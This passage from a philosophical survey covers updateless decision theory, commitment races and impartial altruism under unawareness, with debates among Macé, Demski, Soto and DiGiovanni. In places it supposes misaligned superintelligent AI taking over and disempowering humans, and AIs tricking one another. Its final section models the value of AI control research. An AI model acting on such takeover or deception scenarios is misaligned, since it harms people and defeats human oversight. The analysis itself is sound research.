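### Whether a catch-all would be enough

A commenter on the post objected that Alice loses something by being able to revoke her commitment. In ordinary Chicken, if she is almost certain she is committing first against a rational opponent, she should commit to daring, and any way out weakens her position. If she suspects her model is imperfect, she can be somewhat cautious, but the commenter thought this amounted to starting with a different probability distribution.

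One author took this as a proposal to give Alice a catch-all, and agreed that she should have one because it could reduce the risk of a bad commitment. If she feared a bad enough result from daring against an unknown type, she might plan to swerve, much as the policy-maker might decide against solar radiation management.

But even with the catch-all, Alice has to decide what to do once she thinks of crazy predictors specifically. She can keep judging her commitment by the old prior, in which they were an unnamed part of the catch-all, or judge it by the prior she would have had if she had thought of them. The author thought the second approach was better. This reply seems right, and it applies even if de Canson is correct that awareness growth is always refinement, because an updateless agent that learns to divide an old possibility more finely still has to decide whether to reconsider its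 policy.

The commenter also appealed to the counterpart of Awareness Reflection for ordinary evidence. Under that principle, if Alice expects to become more confident that her opponent is crazy, she should be more confident already. The author answered that Alice doesn't expect this, because she isn't aware of crazy predictors when the game begins. An agent can expect its awareness to grow without expecting its opinion of a policy to go up or down.

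### Kokotajlo's objection

Kokotajlo thought the commitment race would start again in a different form. Agents can influence one another's priors by doing things that others hadn't thought of. Someone who knows that you follow EA-OMU can commit to an outlandish threat. Finding out about it expands your awareness, even though you don't treat it as ordinary evidence. You then adopt a prior that includes agents who make such threats, and may conclude that you should have planned to give in. Everyone therefore has a reason to commit early to shape what others become aware of. He acknowledged that changing someone's reconstructed prior may be harder than changing their beliefs with ordinary evidence, since a threat they had already conceived of wouldn't affect it.

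One of the authors recognized this as the exploitability described in the post, and asked why it was objectionable. If Alice had been aware of crazy predictors from the start and thought them likely enough, she would have planned to swerve. Normal predictors would have taken advantage of that too, so she does no worse than with full awareness. Kokotajlo asked why this was any better than ordinary exploitability, in which someone threatens you because they have learned you give in to threats. The author wondered whether Kokotajlo thought agents should never swerve, however likely they considered crazy predictors to be.

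Kokotajlo also asked what open-mindedness achieves if it doesn't stop the race. The author replied that it lets an agent keep thinking, when it might otherwise commit on the basis of a poor prior for fear of what it would discover. If the agent judges policies by the prior it should have had, it can become aware of more possibilities without abandoning updatelessness. The author also thought that open-mindedness leaves less room for manipulation than ordinary updating, because others have an incentive only to make the agent aware of things it would have wanted to be aware of from the start.

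This reply works for Chicken with two types of predictor, but it is less convincing when there are more. Suppose Alice thinks that a fifth of predictors will dare whatever her policy. If she is aware only of crazy ones, always daring is worth −2 to her, so she swerves. But some might be bluffers, who dare at first but swerve at the last moment if she does not, leaving her with 0. If crazy predictors make up 0.08 of the total and bluffers 0.12, always daring is worth −0.8, which is better than the −1 she gets from swerving. Alice would want to know about both types, but knowing only about the crazy ones makes her choose the wrong policy. A normal predictor would gain by telling her about the crazy ones and not the bluffers.

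Kokotajlo seems right about what open-minded agents would face. They would still race to influence one another, and EA-OMU doesn't protect an agent from someone who chooses which possibilities to reveal. But closed-mindedness isn't an attractive alternative, since a closed-minded agent crashes into every crazy predictor it meets. Kokotajlo accepted that being updateless about empirical matters probably helps somewhat.

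### New ideas and logical discoveries

Kokotajlo also doubted that anyone can cleanly separate empirical evidence from what an agent learns by pure thought. To reconstruct a prior, an agent has to set aside the evidence but keep the results of its thinking. His original concern about updateless agents was that real agents can't work out all the logical consequences of their beliefs in advance. They build up their hypotheses gradually, and the order in which they do so can produce a race.

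Thinking can change an agent's opinions by making it aware of new possibilities or by leading it to logical discoveries about possibilities it already knew. If it occurs to you for the first time that you might be living in a computer simulation, your awareness has grown. If you had already considered this and then notice an argument that makes it likely, you have made a logical discovery. Many real cases involve both. Before learning Newtonian physics, a person has probably never thought of the exact law that force equals mass times acceleration, but they may have imagined an object moving through empty space without slowing down and thought this unlikely.

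EA-OMU covers new possibilities but gives the agent less guidance on logical discoveries. If you become aware of a mathematical proposition and learn its proof at the same moment, applying EA-OMU means asking what credence you should have given the proposition before you knew the proof. Nobody has a good general method for answering that. A co-author agreed this was a problem but thought it affected every decision theory that needs priors over logical propositions. Another commenter thought researchers should tackle such problems first, because so much depends on them.

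Macé and colleagues had listed these problems among those they didn't address in detail. In an appendix, they add that an early AGI may have a prior not based on any reasonable principle. They would like such an agent to be able to revise its commitments when it discovers better principles for setting priors, though they aren't sure that good ones exist. They also leave open whether an agent should be open-minded about its values, and refer readers to the discussion of ontological crises. Alice's payoffs stay the same throughout the game, so she never faces the problem of the agent that loses its concept of an atom.

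### Meacham's ur-priors

A sympathetic commenter pointed out that Meacham had already proposed something similar in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009), which asks how much it matters that people often can't bind themselves to a plan. In an example he takes from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many, God expels her from Eden, a loss worth 10 to her. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so standard decision theory tells her to take every one. She ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing them all.

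Arntzenius and his co-authors think the fault lies in Eve's inability to bind herself rather than in the theory. If she could, she would bind herself to take some finite number of pieces and stay in Eden. Meacham rejects the general principle behind this defense, that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

He also discusses a version of Newcomb's problem that resembles Alice's game. You may take one or both of two transparent boxes. The first contains $1 million only if a nearly infallible predictor expected you to take that box alone, and the second always contains $1,000. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, you should take both boxes once you can see what is in them, so people who follow either theory usually find the first box empty. Someone who follows evidential decision theory and can commit beforehand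 will commit to taking only the first box, and will probably get the million. Similarly, Alice does better against a normal predictor if she doesn't reconsider after seeing its move.

As the commenter recalled it, Meacham's own approach, cohesive decision theory, is to estimate your initial credences (your ur-priors) and follow the plan that is best by those credences. You don't need to be able to bind your future self, because you can work out the best plan again whenever you have to act. The commenter thought this was also the right way to understand an open-minded agent's commitments.

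One of the authors agreed that the theory was relevant and suggested extending it by treating an ur-prior as the prior you would have had, or should have had, if you had been more aware. The ur-prior would then change whenever your awareness grew, and your assessment of a plan would often change too. This is very close to the definition of EA-OMU. The author added that Meacham had applied ur-priors to awareness growth in another paper, although *Binding and Its Consequences* doesn't discuss it. The post was therefore closer to existing philosophy than its references suggest. The post adds the adversary who causes the growth in awareness, and the resulting conflict between ex-ante optimality and unexploitability.

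### When an open-minded agent would close its mind

An agent that follows EA-OMU today could still decide to become closed-minded tomorrow, but Macé and colleagues think it would need at least one of three reasons. Being open-minded might take more computation. The agent might expect its future self to form beliefs or preferences that it doesn't endorse now. Or others might respond differently to a closed-minded agent, for instance because its policy is easier to simulate, which would make its commitment more effective.

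The last reason brings back the commitment race. If Alice thought predictors were more likely to swerve for an agent that never reconsiders, she might give up her open-mindedness before the game began, while she was still unaware of crazy predictors. Macé and colleagues left this problem for future work. Demski (2024) argued for staying open-minded in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*.

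## 2024: Whether updateless agents can stay open to new hypotheses

Macé and colleagues worried about agents whose priors are missing important hypotheses, while Demski worries more about priors that contain too many. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it lives in, but an updateless agent with such a prior may keep making sacrifices for worlds that its observations ruled out long ago.

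### Paying every week

In Demski's version of counterfactual mugging, Omega returns a week after you pay it $100 and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. It will do this every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 every week that it predicted you would have paid on tails.

An updateless agent never stops paying, because a policy of paying is still worth $4,950 on average in any given week according to its prior. Demski assumes that each dollar is worth the same to you, and discounts later weeks to keep the totals finite. After a hundred weeks, you have given away $10,000 because of a coin toss you knew from the start you had lost. Demski expects many people who would happily pay once to feel foolish by then, and he suspects they will feel worse if Omega uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin.

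Several commenters were willing to keep paying. One pointed out that the bet still looks good over another fifty years of life, since at $100 a week you would be risking $260,000 for an equal chance of $26 million. Another saw no real difference between the example and a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Demski admitted that the example mostly persuades people who already agree with him, and said that his next one was better.

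### Lizard World

Suppose your prior gave you equal chances of living on Earth and in Lizard World. The lizards reward anyone whose policy, including what they would do on Earth, is that of an agent who updates in the ordinary way and so refuses to pay Omega. If the reward is worth more than $4,950, the best policy by your prior is to refuse Omega on Earth. If you are updateless, this is still the best policy after you have lived on Earth for years and are sure there are no lizards.

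Lizard World can have the same effect even if it is very unlikely, as long as the lizards' reward is large enough. If your prior gave Lizard World one chance in a thousand, a reward of $5 million would be enough to make you refuse. A broad prior gives some probability to a huge number of strange worlds. People who say that an updateless agent pays Omega assume that none of these worlds affects the decision, which Demski thinks is a large assumption.

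A commenter objected that any Bayesian can have this problem. Someone whose prior favors a God who rewards people after death for not eating apples will never eat an apple. Demski replied that if an agent updates, evidence can lower the probability it gives a bad hypothesis, and designers can correct its estimates of how good its options are. Neither helps an updateless agent, because only the prior probability counts. This is a good reply for Lizard World, which evidence can rule out, but it is weaker for a God who never intervenes before death, since there may be no evidence for either agent to use.

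Another commenter suggested that worlds that reward refusing might cancel out worlds that reward paying, much as remote effects do in simple cluelessness. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case, but he still doubted that everything would cancel. He expected imaginary worlds to influence many decisions more than the agent's knowledge of its own world does.

### Letting the agent catch up

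One remedy is a principle Demski calls Eventual Learning. Let P₀ be the agent's prior and Pₜ its beliefs after updating on everything it has observed up to time t. An ordinary agent acts on Pₜ and an updateless agent on P₀. Under Eventual Learning, the agent chooses the policy that looks best according to P_f(t), where f(t) can lag behind t but has to grow without limit.

For example, the agent could always act on its beliefs from 52 weeks ago. It would pay Omega for the first 52 weeks and then stop, because its year-old beliefs would include the result of the toss. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the agent would keep paying, since its year-old beliefs would never include the latest toss. It would also stop trying to please the lizards a year after learning that it lived on Earth.

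Demski doesn't fully endorse this principle and offers it mainly to show how an updateless agent can fail to learn. He also describes a stricter condition, Learning-UDT, which requires that for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are best according to Pₙ. Since this includes P₀, the agent remains updateless, but its prior must eventually agree with its later beliefs. He leaves open whether a prior can meet this condition and still be rich enough to learn about problems like counterfactual mugging.

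He also considers treating the hypotheses in a prior as parties to a bargain, an idea he credits to Scott Garrabrant and a writer called Diffractor. Suppose you have $500 and Omega will visit five times. Under Nash bargaining, you choose the policy that maximizes the product of your final wealth if the coin landed heads and your final wealth if it landed tails.

| Times you pay | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
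|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

You should pay twice, whereas you would pay all five times to maximize expected wealth. Demski calls the idea hand-wavy, but hopes that a fair bargain would also give little weight to worlds as greedy as Lizard World. When a commenter asked why the visits had to be repeated, since one very large request would raise the same issue, Demski agreed that bargaining has nothing to do with repetition.

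In Demski's post, an imaginary critic objects that an agent that expects to update has a reason to rewrite itself so that it won't. Demski answers that updateless agents might rewrite themselves too. He knew of no theorem showing that updatelessness "tiles", meaning that agents keep it when they modify themselves or build successors.

A commenter thought it probably doesn't, because a decision made now may be correlated with different things than the same decision made later. A person programming an AI probably thinks like other people, but the AI, facing the same choice a thousand years later, probably thinks like other superintelligent AIs. Demski replied that every tiling theorem needs assumptions, so the question is which ones are acceptable.

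### Choosing a prior for an AI

The post originally had the subtitle ["A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness, with applications to alignment."] In the main application, Demski supposes that we know exactly what people value and can build an updateless AI to pursue it. We still have to choose its prior. If the prior is too broad, the AI will make sacrifices for worlds we don't believe in. If the prior already contains too much information, the AI may turn down bargains we would want it to make. The critic suggests using our own prior. Nobody knows exactly what our prior is, so the AI would have to estimate it by studying people.

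Demski then asks whether the AI should be updateless about this estimate. Suppose we have narrowed the human prior down to P₁ and P₂, and only the AI can work out which is right. If P₁ is right, P₂ may be so bad that even a policy giving the two equal weight would lead to catastrophe. We would want the AI to find out that P₁ is right and stop giving weight to P₂. Demski concludes that an agent should update on which prior is correct, even if it stays updateless about some other things. He thinks people should do the same, because we are still working out which prior we endorse.

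The commenter cousin_it thought an ordinary updateless agent could already stay open to new hypotheses. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation would reveal which is which. An updateless AI that wants money will do the calculation and open the envelope with the $100, or leave both alone if it doesn't have time. It can plan how to respond to what it discovers without replacing its prior.

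Demski answered with the example of an AI that thinks people are equally likely to ultimately value puppies or rainbows, and that will later find out which. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows. Filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. If each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in the world where it is true, the AI does best to wait and make whatever people turn out to value. But some hypotheses are what Demski calls "nosy neighbors." A nosy puppy hypothesis assigns value to puppies everywhere, including in the world where people value rainbows.

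| Policy | Expected value with ordinary hypotheses | Expected value with nosy hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |

With nosy hypotheses, the AI makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies. The same can happen when it is learning which prior is correct. When cousin_it questioned whether nosy hypotheses make sense, Demski replied that they might not, but that a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense that is hard to remove without learning. This answers the objection, but it also shows that the argument about P₁ and P₂ depends on nosy hypotheses, which Demski introduced only in the comments.

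### How much of this is about unawareness

Demski's post never mentions awareness growth. The AI in his argument has conceived of both P₁ and P₂ and is only uncertain which is right. Alice crashed because she lacked a hypothesis she needed, whereas the agent in Lizard World would be better off without one of its hypotheses.

The original idea behind *Open-minded updatelessness*, one of its authors commented, covered two reasons for revising a prior: becoming aware of new possibilities, and reflecting on how to set priors. Demski develops the second, which the paper had mostly left for future work. He takes the name and the idea of judging policies by a corrected prior from the paper, but his argument doesn't need the theory of unawareness.

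Demski comes closest to decision theory under unawareness when he answers the critic's claim that an agent must consider its own beliefs the best available. He replies that this holds only in comparison with beliefs the agent can write out in full. An agent can trust an expert's beliefs, or its own future beliefs, more than its present ones because it doesn't yet know them in detail. In symbols, P_A(X | P_B(X) = y) = y, which means that if agent A learned expert B's credence in X, A would adopt it. Under Awareness Reflection, an agent defers in a similar way to a later self who has conceived of more possibilities.

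The critic answers that you could treat the expert's beliefs as ordinary evidence instead of replacing your prior. But you would have to consider every set of beliefs the expert might hold, and Demski points out that these sets may be too large for you to represent. An agent that can't represent its future beliefs is in much the same position as one that hasn't conceived of them. Demski doesn't use the literature on unawareness, which could have helped him here.

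### Soto's trade-off

Six months earlier, Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) had challenged the idea that superintelligent AIs will avoid conflict because they will all be updateless. The post draws on his work with Demski and on discussions with staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization that published *Open-minded updatelessness*.

Soto argues that every agent faces a trade-off. Information helps you make better choices, but if your choice depends on it, others may be able to manipulate you. Even thinking about an opponent can be risky for this reason, and this risk drives commitment races.

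Soto argues that learning everything first and then deciding which information to use would not avoid the problem, because that decision would itself depend on everything you had learned. You could also learn something for a single purpose and then forget it. For example, if you needed a digit of π only for a quiz show, you could calculate it there, answer the question and erase the digit from your memory. But agents can rarely do this, because they are usually unaware of the exact situations in which information will help or harm them.

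Unawareness matters more to Soto's argument than to Demski's. In a discussion titled *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, Soto said that the world is so complex that any prior will be missing a lot, especially when other agents are involved. An agent can include its prior's incompleteness in the prior itself, which helps, but he thought the agent would still exhaust what its prior covers long before it knew enough to make any permanent commitment.

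Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents don't need to avoid information, because they respond to it the way their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said he had perhaps unfairly caricatured updateless agents as scared of learning. His point was that an agent has to decide in advance which information may affect its actions, and that agents with different priors will decide differently and may then fail to coordinate.

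Yudkowsky is right about what updatelessness means, but his answer relies on the past self having a good enough prior. If Alice does what her past self would have wanted, she drives into a crazy predictor.

Soto also doubted that greater intelligence would solve the problem. Becoming more intelligent makes it easier for an AI to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, AIs that get better at cooperating may also get better at tricking each other. He thought it less likely than not that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness. Two days later, he published another post, *The lattice of partial updatelessness*, about how agents can update on some kinds of information and not others.

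A commenter similarly argued against Demski that an agent may fall into a trap if it updates and is stuck with its prior if it doesn't, and that it can't know in advance which updates are safe, including updates about which prior is correct. Demski answered that an agent could pay Omega a limited number of times to get some of the benefits of both approaches. The commenter replied that the agent would still face the same choice on each visit. Demski saw no conflict between these views, and he seems right, but neither includes a general rule for when to stop paying.

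### Updating on thought but not on observation

Another commenter on Soto's post proposed that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but stay updateless about what they observe. Such agents would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, which should keep commitment races under control. They would refuse to pay Omega if it used a digit of π that they had calculated, but the commenter accepted that loss.

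Soto had two doubts. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that there is no sharp line between truths we know by reasoning and truths we know from experience, so agents might draw it in different places. Even if they agreed on the line, some might gain an advantage by being updateless about logic, especially if they made commitments early. The commenter thought the line was clear enough in practice, because an agent can distinguish its internal calculations from its inputs.

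A later commenter on Demski's post takes a similar position, that agents should rely on their priors about physics but learn about logic. The commenter believes that a condition from a theory called Formal Computational Realism captures this idea and implies something like Eventual Learning, but leaves the proof for future work.

### Work since 2024

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch the kind of tiling result that Demski had lacked. Earlier researchers studying agents that must prove their actions meet some standard had run into Löb's theorem, which limits what a logical system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. Armstrong noted in 2013 that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he gave no positive result. Demski and colleagues study several versions of updateless decision theory for agents that maximize expected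 utility. If such a result shows that an agent with a fixed prior would choose to keep it, that would support Demski's imaginary critic, but it wouldn't show that the prior was good.

Macé and colleagues considered writing a follow-up on when an open-minded agent would choose to become closed-minded, but they don't appear to have published it. A reply to Soto partly answers the question. Open-minded updatelessness can itself recommend becoming closed-minded if the agent knows of specific reasons why staying open-minded could be harmful, such as others punishing it, and considers them likely enough. If it knows of none, it would be arbitrary to assume that staying open-minded does more harm than good, so it may as well stay open-minded.

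## 2025: The argument that unawareness leaves impartial altruists clueless

In 2021, Roussos argued that longtermists are probably unaware of the most important effects of their actions. In mid-2025, Anthony DiGiovanni, an AI safety researcher, made a much longer case in a sequence of four posts, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*. He wrote it for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. An impartial altruist, in his usage, gives moral weight to all the consequences of an action, however distant. He argues that concern for the impartial good gives such a person no reason to prefer any course of action to any other, including doing nothing.

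His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The impartial good gives you a reason to choose one action over another only if that action has better expected consequences, counting all the effects that matter most.
2. You can describe many possible futures only coarsely, and there are others you have never conceived of.
3. Any precise expected value therefore depends on a guess about what these futures are worth.
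4. Your evidence, principles and intuitions don't single out one such guess, so your beliefs should be imprecise.
5. If your beliefs are imprecise, one action has better expected consequences than another only if it does better on every probability function your beliefs include.
6. For any two actions an altruist is likely to consider, some of these functions favor one action and some favor the other.

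**Conclusion:** The impartial good gives you no reason to choose either action, and you should suspend judgment about which is better.

DiGiovanni doesn't prove that every pair of actions is like this. He goes through the reasons people have given for thinking that some actions are better and argues that none of them works.

### What expected value requires

Suppose the world is in either state X or state Y, and Y is three times as likely as X. Action B saves two more lives than action A in X, while A saves one more life than B in Y. A saves more lives on average, because 3/4 × 1 is more than 1/4 × 2. You don't know which state is real, but you know what each action achieves in each state, so you know what you are trading off.

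An altruist's values can supply such numbers only for possible worlds that the altruist can describe in full. DiGiovanni represents these values by a function v, which gives each world a number based on things like the welfare of every being in it. Nobody can picture a world in that much detail. People think instead about what he calls hypotheses, such as "misaligned ASI takes over," meaning that an artificial superintelligence that doesn't share human goals takes control. This hypothesis covers a huge number of worlds, some much better than others, and v doesn't assign a value to the hypothesis as a whole. Other worlds don't fall under any hypothesis that anyone has thought of.

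He calls both problems unawareness. Refinement would help with hypotheses that are too coarse, and expansion with missing ones.

A coarse description of the future leaves out exactly the details that an impartial altruist cares about. Coarse descriptions are often good enough for other decisions because the missing details don't matter. For example, a die can land in countless positions, but a gambler cares only about the number on top.

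This is also his answer to Greaves and MacAskill, who thought that failing to draw a distinction was much like being uncertain which possibility is true. An uncertain agent can at least say what each possibility is worth. You could calculate with your best guess of each hypothesis's average value, but those guesses would come from an additional model rather than from v, so you would have to justify them separately. Theorems showing that a coherent agent acts *as if* it maximizes expected utility don't justify them, because they don't imply that the agent should make decisions by assigning numbers to hypotheses.

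### Unawareness-inclusive expected value

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, proposes replacing ordinary expected value with unawareness-inclusive expected value (UEV). You start with the hypotheses you are aware of, arranged so that they don't overlap, and add a catch-all for everything else. For each hypothesis h, including the catch-all, you choose a set W(h) of token worlds, which are rough sketches that stand in for the worlds h covers. For the hypothesis that misaligned ASI takes over, one sketch might have the AI fill the reachable universe with paperclips and another might have it leave 1% of the universe to humans.

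You then give each token world w a value v(w). You don't know how to weigh the token worlds precisely, so you use a set P of probability functions. One function might make the paperclips four times as likely as the other outcome, and another might do the reverse. For a single function p in P, the expected value of a strategy s is

EVₚ(s) = Σₕ Σ p(w | s) × v(w), where the inner sum runs over the worlds w in W(h),

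and the UEV is the set of all these expected values:

UEV(s) = {EVₚ(s) : p is in P}.

Strategy s₁ is better than s₂ if and only if EVₚ(s₁) is greater than EVₚ(s₂) for every p in P. If neither strategy is better, and their expected values aren't equal for every p, they are incomparable. The maximality rule that Mogensen applied to charities uses this test.

DiGiovanni often uses the example of advocating for the welfare of digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be able to suffer. To see how UEV works, suppose you assign probability 0.8 to the outcomes you can describe, in which advocating is worth 10 and not advocating is worth 5. The remaining 0.2 goes to the catch-all, which has two token worlds. Something you haven't thought of makes advocacy worth 60 in one and −60 in the other, while not advocating is worth 0 in both. You don't know how to divide the 0.2 between these worlds, so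 P includes several ways of doing it.

| Probability function | Unknown factor favors advocacy | Unknown factor opposes it | Advocating | Not advocating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.15 | 0.05 | 14 | 4 | +10 |
| p₂ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| p₃ | 0.05 | 0.15 | 2 | 4 | −2 |

Advocating is better on p₁ and p₂ but worse on p₃, so the two strategies are incomparable.

Two strategies are incomparable when the difference between their UEVs is positive on some functions and negative on others. This is true of advocating, whose UEV runs from 2 to 14, and not advocating, whose UEV is 4. Overlapping ranges alone don't make strategies incomparable. Suppose a third strategy had all the effects of advocating and also gave someone a pleasant afternoon worth 1. Its UEV would run from 3 to 15, which overlaps almost completely with the range for advocating, but it would be better by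 1 on every function.

Incomparable strategies are not equally good either. If two strategies were equally good, even the smallest bonus to one would make it better. Here, a bonus of 3 for advocating would make all three differences positive, so advocating would be better. But a bonus of 1 changes them to 11, 5 and −1, so you still can't say which strategy is better. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening, and DiGiovanni relies on it throughout the sequence.

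Oddly, this test can also leave you with no reason to choose a safe intervention over a risky one. Suppose one intervention is worth 1 more than doing nothing on every probability function, and another is worth 10 more on some functions and 10 less on others. Only the first is certain to be an improvement on doing nothing, but the two are incomparable with each other.

### The case against a best guess

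A few months earlier, in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), DiGiovanni had argued against averaging probabilities like p₁, p₂ and p₃, or choosing the one that seems most plausible. His main example, which Nicolas Macé wrote, is about someone trying to work out whether campaigning for a pause in AI development would make an existential catastrophe less likely. A pause could give safety researchers time to catch up and governments time to prepare. But it could come too early to help, or careful developers might obey it while reckless ones carried on. After a lot of thought, she can't say that either side has the better case, and the two don't seem equally strong. If forced to guess, she would say that a pause would help, but the guess feels arbitrary.

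Suppose she had given some weight to the nearly 34,000 people who signed an open letter calling for a pause, and the number then rises to 40,000. If she had thought the two sides were exactly balanced, the new signatures should make her favor a pause. But DiGiovanni thinks she should still have no idea whether to favor one. She updates every probability function in her set on the new signatures, but they aren't enough to make all the functions agree.

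Many people accept imprecision in simpler cases. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly, and Clifton concludes that the only question left is how imprecise our beliefs should be in each case. The example seems weaker than he suggests, because a defender of precise credences can say the friend is silly to report digits nobody needs, or to think she can measure her own beliefs so finely.

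One objection is that an interval replaces one arbitrary number with two. *Should you go with your best guess?* concedes that the endpoints are arbitrary, because the principles we reason by are themselves vague. DiGiovanni answers that a set of functions is still less arbitrary than a single one, and that having to make some arbitrary choices doesn't justify making more. He gives a similar answer to the suggestion that you weight the functions by how plausible they seem. You would then need a reason for those exact weights, and you probably don't have one.

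Another objection is that you have to do something, and your choices will reveal a precise belief. He replies by distinguishing betting odds from degrees of belief, which he takes to be judgments about plausibility. You can choose between two actions without believing that either has better consequences, for example because you promised to do one of them.

*Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) gives the standard argument against imprecise credences, which is that an agent who has them could turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose your credence in a proposition ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. One bet costs you $10 if the proposition is true and pays $15 if it is false. A second bet pays $15 if it is true and costs $10 if it is false. Each bet has a negative expected value on some of your probability functions, so the maximality rule lets you refuse each one when it is offered, even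 though accepting both would guarantee you $5.

DiGiovanni replies to arguments like this that nothing stops you from choosing the options that avoid the loss. Accepting both bets is better than refusing both on every function, so you can plan to accept them and then do so without acting against any preference. This reply works if you evaluate whole plans, but it is less clear why you should stick to the plan once you have refused the first bet and only the second is left.

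Another defense of precise beliefs is that they perform better. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that performance alone can't determine which beliefs to hold. If "winning" means avoiding choices that are worse whatever happens, a very wide range of beliefs qualifies. If it means doing well on average, you need probabilities to calculate the average, but which probabilities to use is the original question. They think you also need principles that don't appeal to results, such as Occam's razor, which favors simpler hypotheses.

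This doesn't show that anyone's beliefs should be as imprecise as the sequence's conclusion requires. DiGiovanni says in the January post that accepting imprecise beliefs doesn't by itself imply big changes in what altruists should work on.

### Why intuition isn't precise enough

People often make good decisions without listing every possible outcome. You can be confident that a sandwich won't kill you, even though you haven't considered every way it might. DiGiovanni thinks this confidence comes from understanding how sandwiches and bodies work well enough to rule out most surprises, and from the many sandwiches you and others have eaten safely. He accepts intuition as a reasonable guide where it has this kind of support.

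He thinks it has little support for questions about how an action affects all welfare everywhere. Nobody has experience of superintelligent AI, civilizations that have spread through space, or whatever might happen in other universes. The same is true of some events in the next decade. An AI takeover could be only a few years away, but the number of unfamiliar things that could happen before then matters more than the number of years. If AI greatly speeds up technological progress, we may understand those few years no better than people in 1900 understood the century ahead.

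The track record is also discouraging. People who gave early warnings about the dangers of advanced AI may have encouraged others to found the companies now building it. Altruists have also kept discovering larger groups of beings to worry about. Someone may begin with global poverty, then notice that farmed animals outnumber people and that wild animals outnumber farmed ones, and later consider everyone in the far future and then beings elsewhere in the multiverse. Each step can change which effects matter most, and there may be more steps.

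An altruist working on AI has to compare the tiny probabilities that a project will prevent a takeover and that it will cause one. DiGiovanni knows of no evidence that people can estimate such things precisely. The best evidence that intuition can handle complicated questions comes from superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Their snap judgments about wars and elections are much better than chance, but those are familiar kinds of events, and forecasters can check their answers.

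One objection is that an intuition favoring advocacy should count for something if it is even slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni agrees that you should update on the intuition, but denies that it acts as a tiebreaker. In the example above, suppose you trust your intuition enough to shift 0.01 of probability from the unfavorable token world to the favorable one in every probability function. The differences become 11.2, 5.2 and −0.8, so the strategies are still incomparable.

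He also doubts that we know our intuitions are better than chance on such questions. Random errors might average out, but intuitions may reflect things unrelated to the truth, such as what our friends believe or what we enjoy working on, and we don't know in which direction these influences push us. The point about bias is fair, but the reply about tiebreakers depends on the set of probability functions being wide. If p₃ had given a difference of −0.5, the same small update would have settled the question.

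### Why the set of probabilities should be wide

DiGiovanni gives two reasons for thinking that the set is wide. The first is that we have very little idea what the catch-all contains. Suppose you support advocacy for digital minds and then realize that it might help misaligned AIs take over, by making people more sympathetic to them. This might be a reason to expect the possibilities you still haven't thought of to be worse too. To check with Bayes' rule, you would need to know how likely you were to have this idea if those possibilities were mostly good, and how likely if they were mostly bad. It is hard to see where you would get these probabilities.

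The possibilities we have thought of are also unlikely to be a fair sample of all possibilities. People who want to act may mostly think of reasons to act, while people who are afraid of doing harm may mostly think of risks. What occurs to us also depends on our interests, what we read and who we talk to. We don't know the direction of the overall bias, so we can't correct for it.

The second reason is that the hypotheses we do have remain coarse, however carefully we divide them. You could avoid the need for a catch-all by sorting all possible futures into categories, using questions such as whether it is easy to tell which AIs are sentient and whether the public sympathizes with them. But even the 1,024 categories produced by ten yes-or-no questions would each cover very different futures. If you know that misaligned AIs tend to cooperate more with people who treat them well, you still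 need to know how much more before you can say whether advocacy does more good than harm. DiGiovanni concludes that you would need something like a catch-all within each category.

### Working on AI control

He applies the argument to AI control, research on preventing AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned. In his model, one of four kinds of future will soon become permanent, and AI control matters only because it changes their probabilities. The table gives his ranges. The changes in probability must add up to zero, so the changes for the other three futures determine the change for malevolent humans.

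| Future | Change in probability caused by the work | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue: AIs disempower humans and colonize space | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent: relatively benevolent humans colonize space | −0.005 to 0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent: relatively malevolent humans colonize space | Set by the other three | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other: everything else, including no colonization from Earth | −0.021 to 0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

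Suppose the work makes the rogue future less likely by 0.02. Of this, 0.01 goes to the benevolent future, 0.001 to the malevolent one and 0.009 to the rest. If the four futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, the work is worth

−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = 0.0058.

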